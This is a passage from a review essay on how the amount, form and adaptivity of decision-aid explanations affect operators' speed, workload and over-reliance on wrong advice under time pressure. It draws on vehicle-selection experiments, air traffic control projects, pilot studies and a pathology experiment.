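In several of the vehicle experiments, people made decisions faster with the most detailed display than with a less detailed one, although adding information to a screen does sometimes slow people down. The table gives the average time for a correct decision, in seconds.

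| Experiment | Time limit | No or low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | – | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| 2024 | 25 | 11.9 | – | 10.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 15.7 |

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested 193 students and other members of the public. People given high detail were 4.5 seconds faster than people given medium detail and rated their workload lower, at 53 out of 100 instead of 58.

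The reason is probably that the high-detail display left participants less to work out. The medium display showed only the aid's finished scores, so to check a travel time of 26, a participant had to find the rain on the map and add 6 to 20. The high-detail display showed the rain symbol and the 6 next to the bar, so the participant only had to compare them with the map, which is quicker. ISA gives a controller only a landing time, so the controller still has to reconstruct how ISA arrived at it.

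The 2025 row comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, in which Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students no, medium or high detail. Each student completed one set of missions with a recommendation and another without, and the times in the table average the two. Students with high detail were again faster than those with medium detail, but students with no detail were the fastest. Students who saw the detail may have been slower partly because they also had to judge whether it was accurate.

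The same experiment tested giving operators the detail without the recommendation, which some researchers favour because it makes operators think for themselves. Students did examine the detail slightly more closely without a recommendation, judging its accuracy correctly in 94% of missions, compared with 93% when they had one. But averaged over all amounts of detail, they chose the right vehicle in 85% of missions without a recommendation and 89% with one, and they took 17.4 seconds instead of 16.1. Detail significantly improved the accuracy of their choices only when it came with a recommendation. For an operator with little time, replacing the recommendation with more detail therefore seems unwise, at least when the recommendation is right more than 80% of the time, as it was here.

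Studies outside this laboratory also report time savings. In experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to system upsets when displays were more transparent. The review also includes some evidence that operators started evasive drone manoeuvres sooner with such displays.

People have to learn to use the detail before it saves them time. In the second experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 88 students completed three sets of 50 missions. Even after 25 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions, students with high detail were no faster or more accurate in the first set than students with low detail, but by the third set they were both faster and more accurate. An operator who sees a detailed explanation for the first time in an emergency may therefore spend time reading it without benefiting.

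Designers can also take detail off the screen and give it to operators before the task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants do a simplified ship collision-avoidance task and told them beforehand which facts the decision aid used. This made participants more willing to follow the aid, and they performed better.

### Agreement with wrong advice

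The accuracy gains come almost entirely from operators accepting right advice more often, rather than catching wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was wrong in a quarter of the missions. Among students who saw no other aid to judgement, more detail cut under-reliance from 15% to 9% but over-reliance only from 28% to 27%.

At those rates, students would make about 82 correct decisions in 100 missions with low detail and 86.5 with high detail. Before rounding, the gain is 4.75 correct decisions, of which 4.5 come from accepting right advice. That gain is useful if both kinds of error are equally serious. But if following wrong advice can cause a collision while rejecting right advice only causes a delay, the extra detail does little to reduce the more serious risk.

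In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's vehicle experiments. When given more detail, participants accepted more right advice, decided faster and felt their workload was lower, but they were no more likely to reject wrong advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. Because all six experiments used much the same task and display, the pooled result is strong evidence about this design but weaker evidence about others.

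The displays were faithful, so poor faithfulness can't explain the result. When the aid overlooked the rain, the graph reflected that omission. But it also outlined the wrong bar in green and labelled the wrong vehicle as better, which made the case for that vehicle look complete. Participants could find the error only by looking back at the map. The detail saved them time, especially if they skipped this check.

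The experiment in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* directly measured how often participants checked the aid's advice, which they could do with a calculator for a small financial penalty. When the aid gave more detail, they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They apparently treated the detail as a substitute for checking, although it came from the same aid as the advice.

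Operators are more likely to follow an aid's wrong recommendations when the aid is usually right, even if they have a lot of detail. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with high detail followed 24% of the wrong recommendations when the aid worked correctly in 65% of missions, and 35% when it worked correctly in 90%. Real systems in control towers and cockpits should be wrong much less often, so operators may have even less reason to study the detail.

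A label showing how confident the system is would take far less time to read than a graph. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of the students in the 2024 experiment such a label. "Highly confident" meant that the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students with labels followed 26% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 36% for students without labels. But they also rejected 13% of its right recommendations instead of 9%, and took almost two seconds longer. These effects roughly balanced out, so students with labels did no better overall.

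The label also didn't make the detailed display more useful. Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that a label expressing uncertainty prompted students to study the graph closely when an error was likely. A specific warning such as "Rain not included" might work better, because the operator would know what to check.

### Crowded screens

In two experiments reported in 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues avoided clutter and loading delays because they wanted participants to use the detail. Their participants also handled one decision at a time. In a control room, operators have to divide their attention between the same detail and everything else on the screen.

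ISA shows the position numbers in magenta, a colour it reserves for its own information, and displays an explanation only when the controller hovers over a number. If it instead showed a ten-word explanation beside each of ten aircraft, the controller would face 100 words, or 25 seconds of reading, and would have to find the relevant ten among them. Hovering keeps the display clear but requires a mouse movement, which takes about a second, as long as reading four words.

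More detail also suits some people better than others. According to *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), people who are better at controlling their attention may benefit more from a transparent display. A startled pilot has much less control over attention than a student in a quiet laboratory, and so might struggle to use a detailed display. The experiment didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to design emergency displays for how well people can use them under extreme stress, rather than under average conditions.

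### From students to professionals

Nearly all of these figures come from people who had learned the task that day. They earned course credits, an hourly payment or a bonus of up to about 30 Australian dollars, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In most of the experiments they found out after every mission whether they had been right, whereas an operator may never learn that a rejected recommendation was correct.

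The aids were wrong far more often than a usable system would be, because experimenters need enough errors to analyze. The screen also showed everything the students needed to work out the right answer, at least in principle. But a controller also uses knowledge that isn't on the display, such as how a particular airline's crews tend to fly the approach.

Laboratory tasks are still useful for comparing displays. If people read a finished score more slowly than the sum that produced it, the extra mental step is likely to slow professionals down too, unless experience has made it automatic. The direction of such a difference should carry over to professionals better than its size. The 4.5-second difference between medium and high detail might shrink to one second for an expert, or disappear.

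In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings, shown at four levels of detail. Tatasciore and colleagues list this experiment among studies with experts, including ones on nuclear plant control and soldiers' movements, that generally support the benefits of transparency. But they also cite its warning that designers should take care when adding detail to time-critical decisions.

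Experts also often watch a system that is already acting and step in if necessary, whereas the students accept or reject one proposal after another. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that transparency in a whole work system can change who does what and how a team works together, and that testing a single display won't reveal these effects. A navigator supervising such a system needs enough detail to tell what it will do next as well as whether its advice is right.

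### Text, graphics and speech

The form of an explanation can matter as much as the amount of detail. In the invented vehicle mission, a full explanation in words would be "Vehicle 2 is faster, since rain delays vehicle 1 by six minutes, and harder to spot, but uses more fuel." The table's estimate for graphics assumes that a practised reader needs half a second for each of three pairs of bars and another half second for the rain symbol.

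| Form | Time to take in | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 seconds | Can name an exact cause | Slow for comparing several numbers |
| Graphics | 2 seconds | Quick comparisons | Takes up space, and people must learn the symbols |
| Speech | 8 seconds | Leaves the eyes free | The listener can't skim it, and it competes with the radio |

Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study were faster with more detail, while those in some earlier vehicle studies were slower or felt no less workload. Gegoff and colleagues think this is because they used graphics, whereas the earlier studies mostly put the extra detail into text. This is plausible, but the studies may have differed in other ways too.

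Text can also have no effect. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants in a simulated task used a decision aid to try to identify a hostile ship. A written statement of the aid's reasons changed neither their accuracy nor the number of steps they took before deciding, which averaged 16.5 with the statement and 15.1 without. The aid itself did save steps, so participants seem to have benefited from its advice but either ignored the reasons or learned nothing new from them.

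Graphics are best for comparing a few numbers on a scale the operator knows, as the vehicle task requires. They are less suited to explaining a single cause. "BAW412 approaching too fast" would need an icon for the aircraft, another for speed and a way to show "too". The controller would have to remember what they all mean, so a graphic is unlikely to work better than the text at one second.

In the earlier 12-second example, a 20-word spoken explanation would delay the action until 12.5 seconds if the operator waited for it to finish. A four-word explanation takes 1.6 seconds, and a controller can turn to the radar while listening. Word order matters more in speech than on a screen because a listener can't skip ahead to the important part. The callsign should come first, because a controller who hears "Too fast, BAW412" learns the problem before knowing which aircraft has it.

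Venditti and colleagues suggest spreading information over sight, hearing and touch in future versions. A vibration or tone can prompt an operator to look at the screen, though it can't explain anything alone. That could help the controller in Stroeve and colleagues' scenario, who looks away and misses a sequence change. Spoken reasons would be harder to use in a tower, where controllers spend much of their time talking with pilots. A short tone followed by four words on the screen would avoid that problem, provided the controller can distinguish the tone from the other alarms in the room.

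## Adjusting explanations to workload and stress

A controller who can read a ten-word explanation in light traffic may have time for only four words when traffic is heavy. Software could shorten explanations at busy moments and lengthen them afterwards, but it would have to recognise when the controller is busy, and current methods often get this wrong.

### The control loop

An adaptive display repeats four steps:

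1. Measure the situation, such as the number of aircraft and the seconds left, and the operator, through gaze, heartbeat or brain activity.
2. Estimate the operator's workload or stress.
3. Choose the length, detail and channel of the next explanation.
4. Watch how the operator responds, and adjust.

A hypothetical adaptive version of ISA might count fourteen aircraft, estimate that the controller is overloaded, and show "BAW412 approaching too fast" instead of a line with distances and speeds. If the controller didn't look at the text within three seconds, the software would play a tone.

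Step 4 is harder than it seems because a controller who accepts a sequence change within two seconds may have understood it at once or may have stopped checking. If the software counts quick acceptance as success, it will gradually favour explanations that get accepted quickly, whether or not the advice is right.

The European research project CODA has designed such a loop for air traffic control, though its assistant mainly adjusts how much work it takes over. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which the team developed in workshops with expert controllers. The software assesses the traffic and the controller's tasks and mental state, both now and a short time ahead, and then picks one of three modes. It can monitor and inform, recommend taking over some routine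 tasks and wait for approval, or take them over and leave the controller a veto. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart in every mode.

Anticipating high workload matters because a system that reacts only after workload has peaked changes the display at the worst moment. Veyrié and colleagues also want stable triggers, so that the assistant doesn't switch back and forth between modes.

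### What each signal can show

The ratings in this table are rough, because researchers have tested the signals on different tasks and people.

| Signal | Accuracy | Delay | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Good for where someone looks, weaker for workload | Under a second for a glance, longer for a pattern | Cameras need no contact, but light also changes pupil size |
| Heart activity | Uncertain, since stress, fatigue and talking also affect it | Often tens of seconds for changes in rhythm | A chest strap is easy to wear |
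| Brain blood flow | Promising in small trials | Several seconds or more | Sensors on the forehead need calibrating |
| Task load | Good for the demands of the job, not for how this operator is coping | Almost none | Needs no sensor |
| Deadline | As good as the system's prediction | Almost none | Needs no sensor |

Heart rate variability, a respected laboratory measure of mental effort, can fail to track workload in a cockpit. The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and the variation usually shrinks as mental effort increases. Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi (2025), in *Mayday, Mayday!*, measured it in eight professional pilots who dealt with an engine failure and a fuel leak in a simple simulator. It didn't correlate significantly with the workload the pilots reported, either after the emergency actions (0.13) or after they had chosen an airport to divert to (0.29). Both correlations were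 positive, whereas a useful signal should give a negative one. But the sample was small and the pilots found the scenarios fairly easy, so a link might appear under heavier load.

The way developers train a detector can also limit the information it adds. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) describes a detector trained to separate easy task conditions from hard ones, with no check of its output against participants' own workload ratings. A detector like that may mostly measure the difficulty of the task, which control-room software could estimate from the traffic. Sensors are worth using only if they can detect differences between operators facing the same task, such as two controllers with fourteen aircraft each, one of whom slept badly.

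A workload detector that averages over the last ten seconds reacts too slowly to choose the text for a single urgent decision. Suppose workload jumps at the start of the 12-second decision in the earlier example. Five seconds later, half of the detector's data still come from before the jump. By then the operator, who starts reading after 2.5 seconds, has finished a four-word explanation or is halfway through a 20-word one. Such a detector suits a traffic peak that builds over several minutes.

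### Who chooses the amount of detail

The designer can set the amount of detail in advance or let the operator or the system adjust it. Veyrié and colleagues call automation *adaptable* when the operator makes the change, *adaptive* when the system does, and *hybrid* when either can.

A fixed display is the easiest to test and to learn. Operators always find the same information in the same place, but there will be too much of it on a busy day and too little on a quiet one.

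Letting operators choose the level of detail may be a good compromise. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 in two experiments with students, using their vehicle task. In one, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty from 1 to 10, and then chose low or high detail. They chose high detail on 39% of missions, which they rated 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. In the other, 88 students began each mission with low detail and could add more with one click, which they did on 43% of missions.

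The overall average was 41%, but students varied widely: 33 of the 161 never chose high detail and 16 always did. Students were no more accurate overall when they could choose than with either fixed display, and in the first experiment they rated their workload higher when they had to choose. Tatasciore and colleagues couldn't tell whether the detail helped on the missions where students asked for it, because those missions were probably already harder.

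Students also did not ask for more detail significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of missions, against 37%). Losing a small bonus is a poor stand-in for a collision, but the result is a reason not to assume that operators will ask for explanations when the stakes are high. Clicking to ask also uses up time when the deadline is short.

The paper's pooled analysis of six experiments, described earlier, compares only fixed displays, so it can't show that operator choice helps. But high detail did better than low detail overall, so an operator who never clicks should probably start with a well-designed detailed graphic, at least for a task like this one.

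If the system chooses the explanation, it can follow written rules or a policy learned from data. Rules such as "under 15 seconds, show one line" are easy to inspect and teach. A learned policy could fit individual operators better, but it needs many examples of overloaded operators and what happened next, and these are rare. Under EASA's proposed ban on learning in service, developers would also have to collect those examples beforehand, mostly in simulators.

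### Proposals without tests

Several published schemes in which the system chooses how to explain are still proposals. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose using brain, heart and eye signals to estimate an operator's trust and adjusting explanations to support it. Their rules include short summaries under high workload, early and calming explanations under stress, and visual or interactive formats when the operator has lost interest.

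One of their rules looks dangerous. It allows a system to respond to poor AI performance with reassuring explanations to recover trust and signs of confidence to reinforce the AI's apparent competence. An operator whose AI is performing badly should usually trust it less. A system that targets trust without checking whether it is deserved could meet that target while increasing over-reliance.

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanations impair decisions once they exceed working memory capacity, and that systems should adjust transparency to the user's mental state in real time. It derives five quantitative predictions, which researchers have yet to test. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues drew up fourteen adaptation strategies for the assistant from the literature and expert interviews, but these are also design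 ideas rather than findings.

### AdaptiveCoPilot and CODA

In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that adjusts a pilot's guidance based on brain measurements. Sensors on the head track blood oxygen at the front of the brain in ten-second windows. Classifiers label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded, and a small language model applies 28 written strategies. An overloaded pilot gets mainly a visual cue, a ghostly hand pointing at the next control, with only essential commands. An underloaded pilot gets more detail in more channels to prevent boredom.

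Eight licensed pilots worked through nine procedures from a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Each did this with the checklist alone, with guidance in randomly chosen formats, and with adaptive guidance.

| Measure | Adaptive compared with checklist alone | Adaptive compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the optimal range | More often | More often |
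| Attention in the optimal range | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception in the optimal range | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made the pilots complacent. They claim in the abstract that adaptive guidance saved time, but their analysis doesn't support this.

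The better working-memory readings are hard to interpret because the same classifiers adjusted the guidance and measured its success. The analysis also lacks some of the brain data from two pilots because of technical problems. A pilot whose working memory is not strained may be leaving more of the work to the system, which would be consistent with the extra errors.

Some of the trouble came from the language model, which kept confusing problems of attention with problems of perception. Three possible labels for each of three mental capacities make only 27 combinations. A fixed table could have matched each combination to a strategy without this confusion, and designers could have checked every row.

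AdaptiveCoPilot gave pilots the next step on a checklist, with no hard deadline and no recommendation to accept or reject. The trial is therefore a useful warning about adaptive guidance, but only indirect evidence about explanations.

A more recent trial used working controllers' tasks but had an even smaller sample. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that four controllers used CODA's assistant in a realistic simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Scalp electrodes monitored their mental state, and the assistant either proposed flights for the AI to handle or took them over. Controllers could ask why it had activated. Stress and fatigue fell, situation awareness improved, and aircraft had fewer conflicts at peak traffic.

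Workload didn't change significantly, partly because the controllers had to monitor the flights they had handed over, but CODA's website lists workload among the improvements. CODA predicted workload and fatigue reasonably accurately, and stress and vigilance less so. The trial tested the whole package, so the results can't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Detecting startle

A startled pilot may need help to recover before any explanation is useful. HAIKU's FOCUS assistant changes the brightness of the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing and points out information the pilot may have missed. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) report in *FOCUS* that five qualified pilots welcomed the assistant after trying it in an Airbus A320 simulator. This doesn't show whether it helps pilots recover sooner. One guided breath takes ten seconds, so the breathing aid suits the minutes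 after a shock better than a 12-second decision.

FOCUS can't yet detect startle automatically, but *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a future addition. Researchers from two HAIKU partners, including some of FOCUS's developers, have tried to build a suitable detector. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 34 people with no flight experience who had done a simplified cockpit task. Five minutes into the task, half of them heard a 100-decibel noise meant to startle them. The others saw the screen switch to reverse video, which was meant to surprise them without startling them.

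A surprised pilot, who sees that events don't match expectations, could benefit from an immediate explanation, but a startled pilot may not take it in.

Sharma and colleagues' best detectors combined heart, pulse, skin and breathing signals. They separated startle from calm with 88.8% accuracy and startle from surprise with 85.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. They distinguished all three states with 74.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Skin conductance and pulse were the most informative signals.

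These figures are fragile because there were only 17 examples of each state, and each test used about a fifth of the data. Each test of distinguishing startle from surprise therefore had about seven cases, so one more error would lower the score by about 14 percentage points. The analysis also took place after the recordings, with the timing of each event already known.

Startled and calm moments were equally common in the data, but pilots on real flights are hardly ever startled. If the detector wrongly flagged 11.2% of calm moments and checked the pilot every three seconds, it would raise about 134 false alarms an hour.

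### When most alarms are false

Workload detectors have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose an operator's workload is high 10% of the time. A detector recognises 80% of the high-workload moments (its *sensitivity*) and correctly stays silent in 80% of the others (its *specificity*). In 1,000 checks, it gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High workload | 80 | 20 | 100 |
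| Normal workload | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms are right, or about 31%. The general formula, where *p* is the share of time with high workload, is:

share of alarms that are right = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

If the interface checks for overload every ten seconds and shortens the explanation whenever it detects it, it will use the short version in about 94 of 360 checks an hour. In 65 of those, the operator had time for the full text. An overloaded operator will still get the full text one time in five. Operators also can't tell why a line is missing. There may be no evidence against the advice, or the software may have left that evidence out because it classified them as too busy to read it.

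Whether this is still worthwhile depends on what a short text gains and loses. Let *B* be its benefit to an overloaded operator and *H* its harm to one who had time for more. Over 1,000 checks, compared with always showing the long text:

shorten on each alarm: 80B − 180H

always show the short text: 100B − 900H

Shortening the text on each alarm is better than always showing the long text only if *B* is more than 2.25 times *H*. If *B* is more than 36 times *H*, it is better to give everyone the short text. The detector is useful only between those limits. Putting the full text one quick click away makes *H* small, so a detector may add little to a good short display that offers this option.

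Waiting for two alarms in a row would make 64% of the responses right, if the detector's errors were independent. But it would miss 36% of the high-workload moments and add a ten-second delay. The errors probably aren't independent, since someone with an unusual heart rhythm may trigger the same mistake all day.

A better remedy is to combine the sensor with information about the situation. If the software acts on alarms only in heavy traffic, when workload is high perhaps 40% of the time, then 73% of those alarms are correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Causse and colleagues describe a similar improvement to FETA, an eye-tracking assistant that says "check speed" when a pilot hasn't looked at the speed for too long. Schwerd and Schulte added flight data to judge whether a lapse mattered, which removed many of the unnecessary alerts.

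### Removing reasons from a busy operator

Even if an adaptive display detects workload and stress perfectly, it removes reasons when the operator is least able to spot an error without them. The advice may also be worst during busy periods. A thunderstorm, for example, brings diversions and extra radio calls, and also takes the model outside its usual conditions.

In the vehicle experiments, extra detail didn't help people reject wrong advice, so removing it might not make them miss more errors. But the detail did make people faster and lower their workload, so removing it could add work for someone who already has too much. Reducing detail when workload is high is a reasonable rule for paragraphs of text, but a poor one for a graphic that reduces how much thinking the operator has to do.

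Which reasons a display omits matters more than how many. In the earlier landing example, both reasons in "Too fast, gap short" favored an abort, so the message suggested an 89% chance of an aborted landing when the model's estimate was 62%. If the display instead gives the strongest reason on each side, speed contributes +1.2 and headwind −0.8. The sum of +0.4 implies a 60% chance, close to the model's estimate. "Too fast, but headwind" is also four words long, so it takes a busy controller no more time to read.

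Always showing the strongest reason against the advice therefore answers the objection well, though less well in some cases. If an aircraft is far too fast and the headwind hardly matters, the same four words make a clear case look close, and the controller may reject good advice. The software can avoid this by comparing the probability implied by the two reasons with the model's own, and by marking a weak counter-reason as weak, as in "Far too fast, slight headwind", which takes only a quarter of a second longer to read.

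The software could also adapt explanations to the deadline instead of the person. It might show four words when less than 15 seconds remain, ten words up to a minute, and the full data beyond that. Operators can learn such a rule in training and predict what they will see. However, the rule depends on the system's estimate of the deadline and ignores the operator's other tasks. A controller with two minutes to decide and fifteen aircraft to manage would get far too much to read. Adding the number of aircraft to the rule would help and would still not require a sensor.

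A constant layout reduces the damage from any remaining mistakes. The recommendation, the main reason and the strongest reason against it always appear in the same places, and only the detail below them changes. If there is no significant reason against the recommendation, the display shows that there is none instead of leaving a gap. The software also makes changes only after a decision is over, so that no line disappears while the operator is reading it.

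These replies have not yet been tested with busy operators. A fair trial would compare an adaptive display with a fixed one that always includes the counter-reason, and would plant wrong advice in both quiet and busy periods. If the adaptive display saved time but led operators to follow more wrong advice in busy periods than the fixed one did, the objection would be right.

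## How time pressure changes reliance on wrong advice

A hurried operator may follow the system's recommendation whether or not the display explains it. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without time pressure. Most participants were lay people who solved puzzles or judged short texts, but one experiment tested 28 pathology professionals. Time pressure often increased over-reliance, though the effect depended on when the advice appeared and how hard it was to check.

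### Two accounts of over-reliance

One account treats over-reliance as a mental shortcut. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, effortful one, and accepting an answer already on the screen takes only the fast one. Anchoring, described earlier, is one such shortcut. Another is assuming that the system is competent simply because it gives an explanation.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer, often unconsciously. If a check would take a minute and a mistake would do little harm, accepting the advice is reasonable.

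The shortcut and effort-saving accounts both predict more over-reliance when time is short, but under different conditions. If people use a shortcut, a deadline should increase over-reliance even when the stakes are high, and an explanation they have no time to examine may only make the advice look more credible. If people are saving effort, a deadline should matter mainly where checking is slow. Explanations they can verify at a glance should then reduce over-reliance, and so should higher stakes.

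Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account on 731 lay people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where they saved people a lot of work, but not in easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer earned more money. These experiments varied effort and reward but not time, so they support the account but don't test its predictions about deadlines.

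### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines using logic puzzles in which lay people played doctors. Each patient was a sick alien with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. More than one medicine could be permissible. The best one, which addressed the most symptoms, earned one point, and any other permissible medicine earned half a point.

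The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. One group of participants saw its advice at once, while a second had to answer first and could then change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without AI, and a fourth worked without AI throughout. Under time pressure, one clock counted down the session and another counted down a suggested 60 seconds per patient. The second clock turned red when the 60 seconds ran out, but participants could still answer after that.

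In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. Among those who saw the advice at once, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the clocks had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 13% of the time.

The first experiment's design may have hidden an effect of time pressure. People who started without the clocks changed their behaviour after one timed shift and stayed quick when the clocks were gone, so their later untimed shifts were a poor comparison. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked a single 20-minute shift, either with or without the clocks.

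| Form of help | Over-reliance, no clocks | Over-reliance, clocks | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| Advice at once | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |

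This time, the time limits clearly raised over-reliance among people who saw the advice at once (p = 0.008). Under pressure, they were faster than people who answered before seeing it, but they also over-relied more. The scores of the three groups with AI didn't differ significantly.

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at once followed much more wrong advice than people who answered first, but the two groups scored about the same. This is in large part because the difference affected only about six puzzles in 100. About 40 of every 100 puzzles came with wrong or inferior advice, and people who saw the advice at once followed it on about 24 of those, compared with about 18 for people who answered first.

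Even in those six puzzles, following the advice loses less than a full point per puzzle. If half of the recommendations were inferior rather than wrong, following all six would earn 1.5 points. Rejecting all six would earn about 3 points, because people often fail to find the best medicine themselves and score 0.51 on average without AI. The loss from following the advice would then be about 1.5 points in 100, or 0.015 on the scale in the table. The measured gap was 0.02, and the margins of error were too wide to detect a difference that small.

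Equal average scores would not be reassuring in a hospital, where a wrong drug can do far more harm than a second-best one. The benefit of speed also depends on the work. In a 20-minute shift, someone who takes 41 seconds per puzzle finishes 29 and earns about 22 points, while someone who takes 55 seconds finishes 22 and earns about 17. That difference matters when patients are queuing, but finishing 14 seconds early may not help at all with a single decision that has a fixed deadline.

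The AI's advice always came with an explanation that named a condition linking the alien's symptoms to the medicine. Swaroop and colleagues therefore can't say whether the explanations increased or reduced over-reliance.

### Which answer comes first

A deadline can also make people rely less on advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. Shortening the time for revision usually reduced their reliance on the AI, while shortening the time to study the problem before the first answer didn't consistently increase it.

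People in a hurry may simply keep the answer they already have, which would explain both this result and the alien puzzles. That answer is the AI's if they see the advice first, or their own if they commit to one beforehand. Changing only the order of the steps could then turn over-reliance into under-reliance.

Haduong and Smith (2024) found less clear-cut results in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 lay people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In earlier research, people were right about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. One group got no explanation, another saw the words that had influenced the AI's answer, highlighted by LIME, and another read a reason written by ChatGPT.

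Each participant judged some reviews under ordinary conditions, with a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. On others, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, or had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Haduong and Smith measured how often people changed a wrong first answer after right advice, and how often they kept a right first answer after wrong advice.

Under the time limit, people accepted right advice less often and resisted wrong advice less often with either type of explanation, and the drop was significant for the ChatGPT text. They got worse at telling right advice from wrong. They can't have merely kept their first answers, because they would then have resisted wrong advice more often. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision", but that can't have been the general pattern, because people would then have accepted right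 advice more often.

The effort account doesn't easily explain how people used their time. Participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit but only 20 with one, although finishing early earned them nothing. They seem to have been anxious rather than calculating. But the threat of losing money made them work harder, as the effort account predicts, and they spent 40% longer on their first answer. Their accuracy hardly changed, probably because extra thought doesn't help much with a task close to guesswork.

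The results on explanations are hard to interpret. ChatGPT made up its reasons, since it could defend either answer for the same review. People still used advice better with these explanations when there was no added pressure, but this benefit disappeared under the time limit. In Haduong and Smith's statistical model, explanations were also associated with people giving up right answers more often. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations per condition, so these measures are noisy.

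### Pathologists with ten seconds

The evidence closest to expert work comes from an experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells in a tissue image. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Pathologists make this estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and it helps determine whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other laboratory professional, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate.

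In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers calculated that preparing and entering an estimate takes at least seven seconds, but pilot participants found seven seconds too short. The ten-second limit left about three seconds for studying the image, the advice and its explanation. The image blurred after seven and a half seconds, and participants could still enter an answer once the time was up.

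AI advice made the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count harmful advice, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA test. By this measure, the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29, a participant who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side.

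Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments (7%) in each condition. This rate can't be compared with the 59% in the alien puzzles, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report, suggests that time pressure made the harmful changes more severe. After those changes, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But each average covers only 19 estimates, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

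Stronger evidence comes from how far the pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

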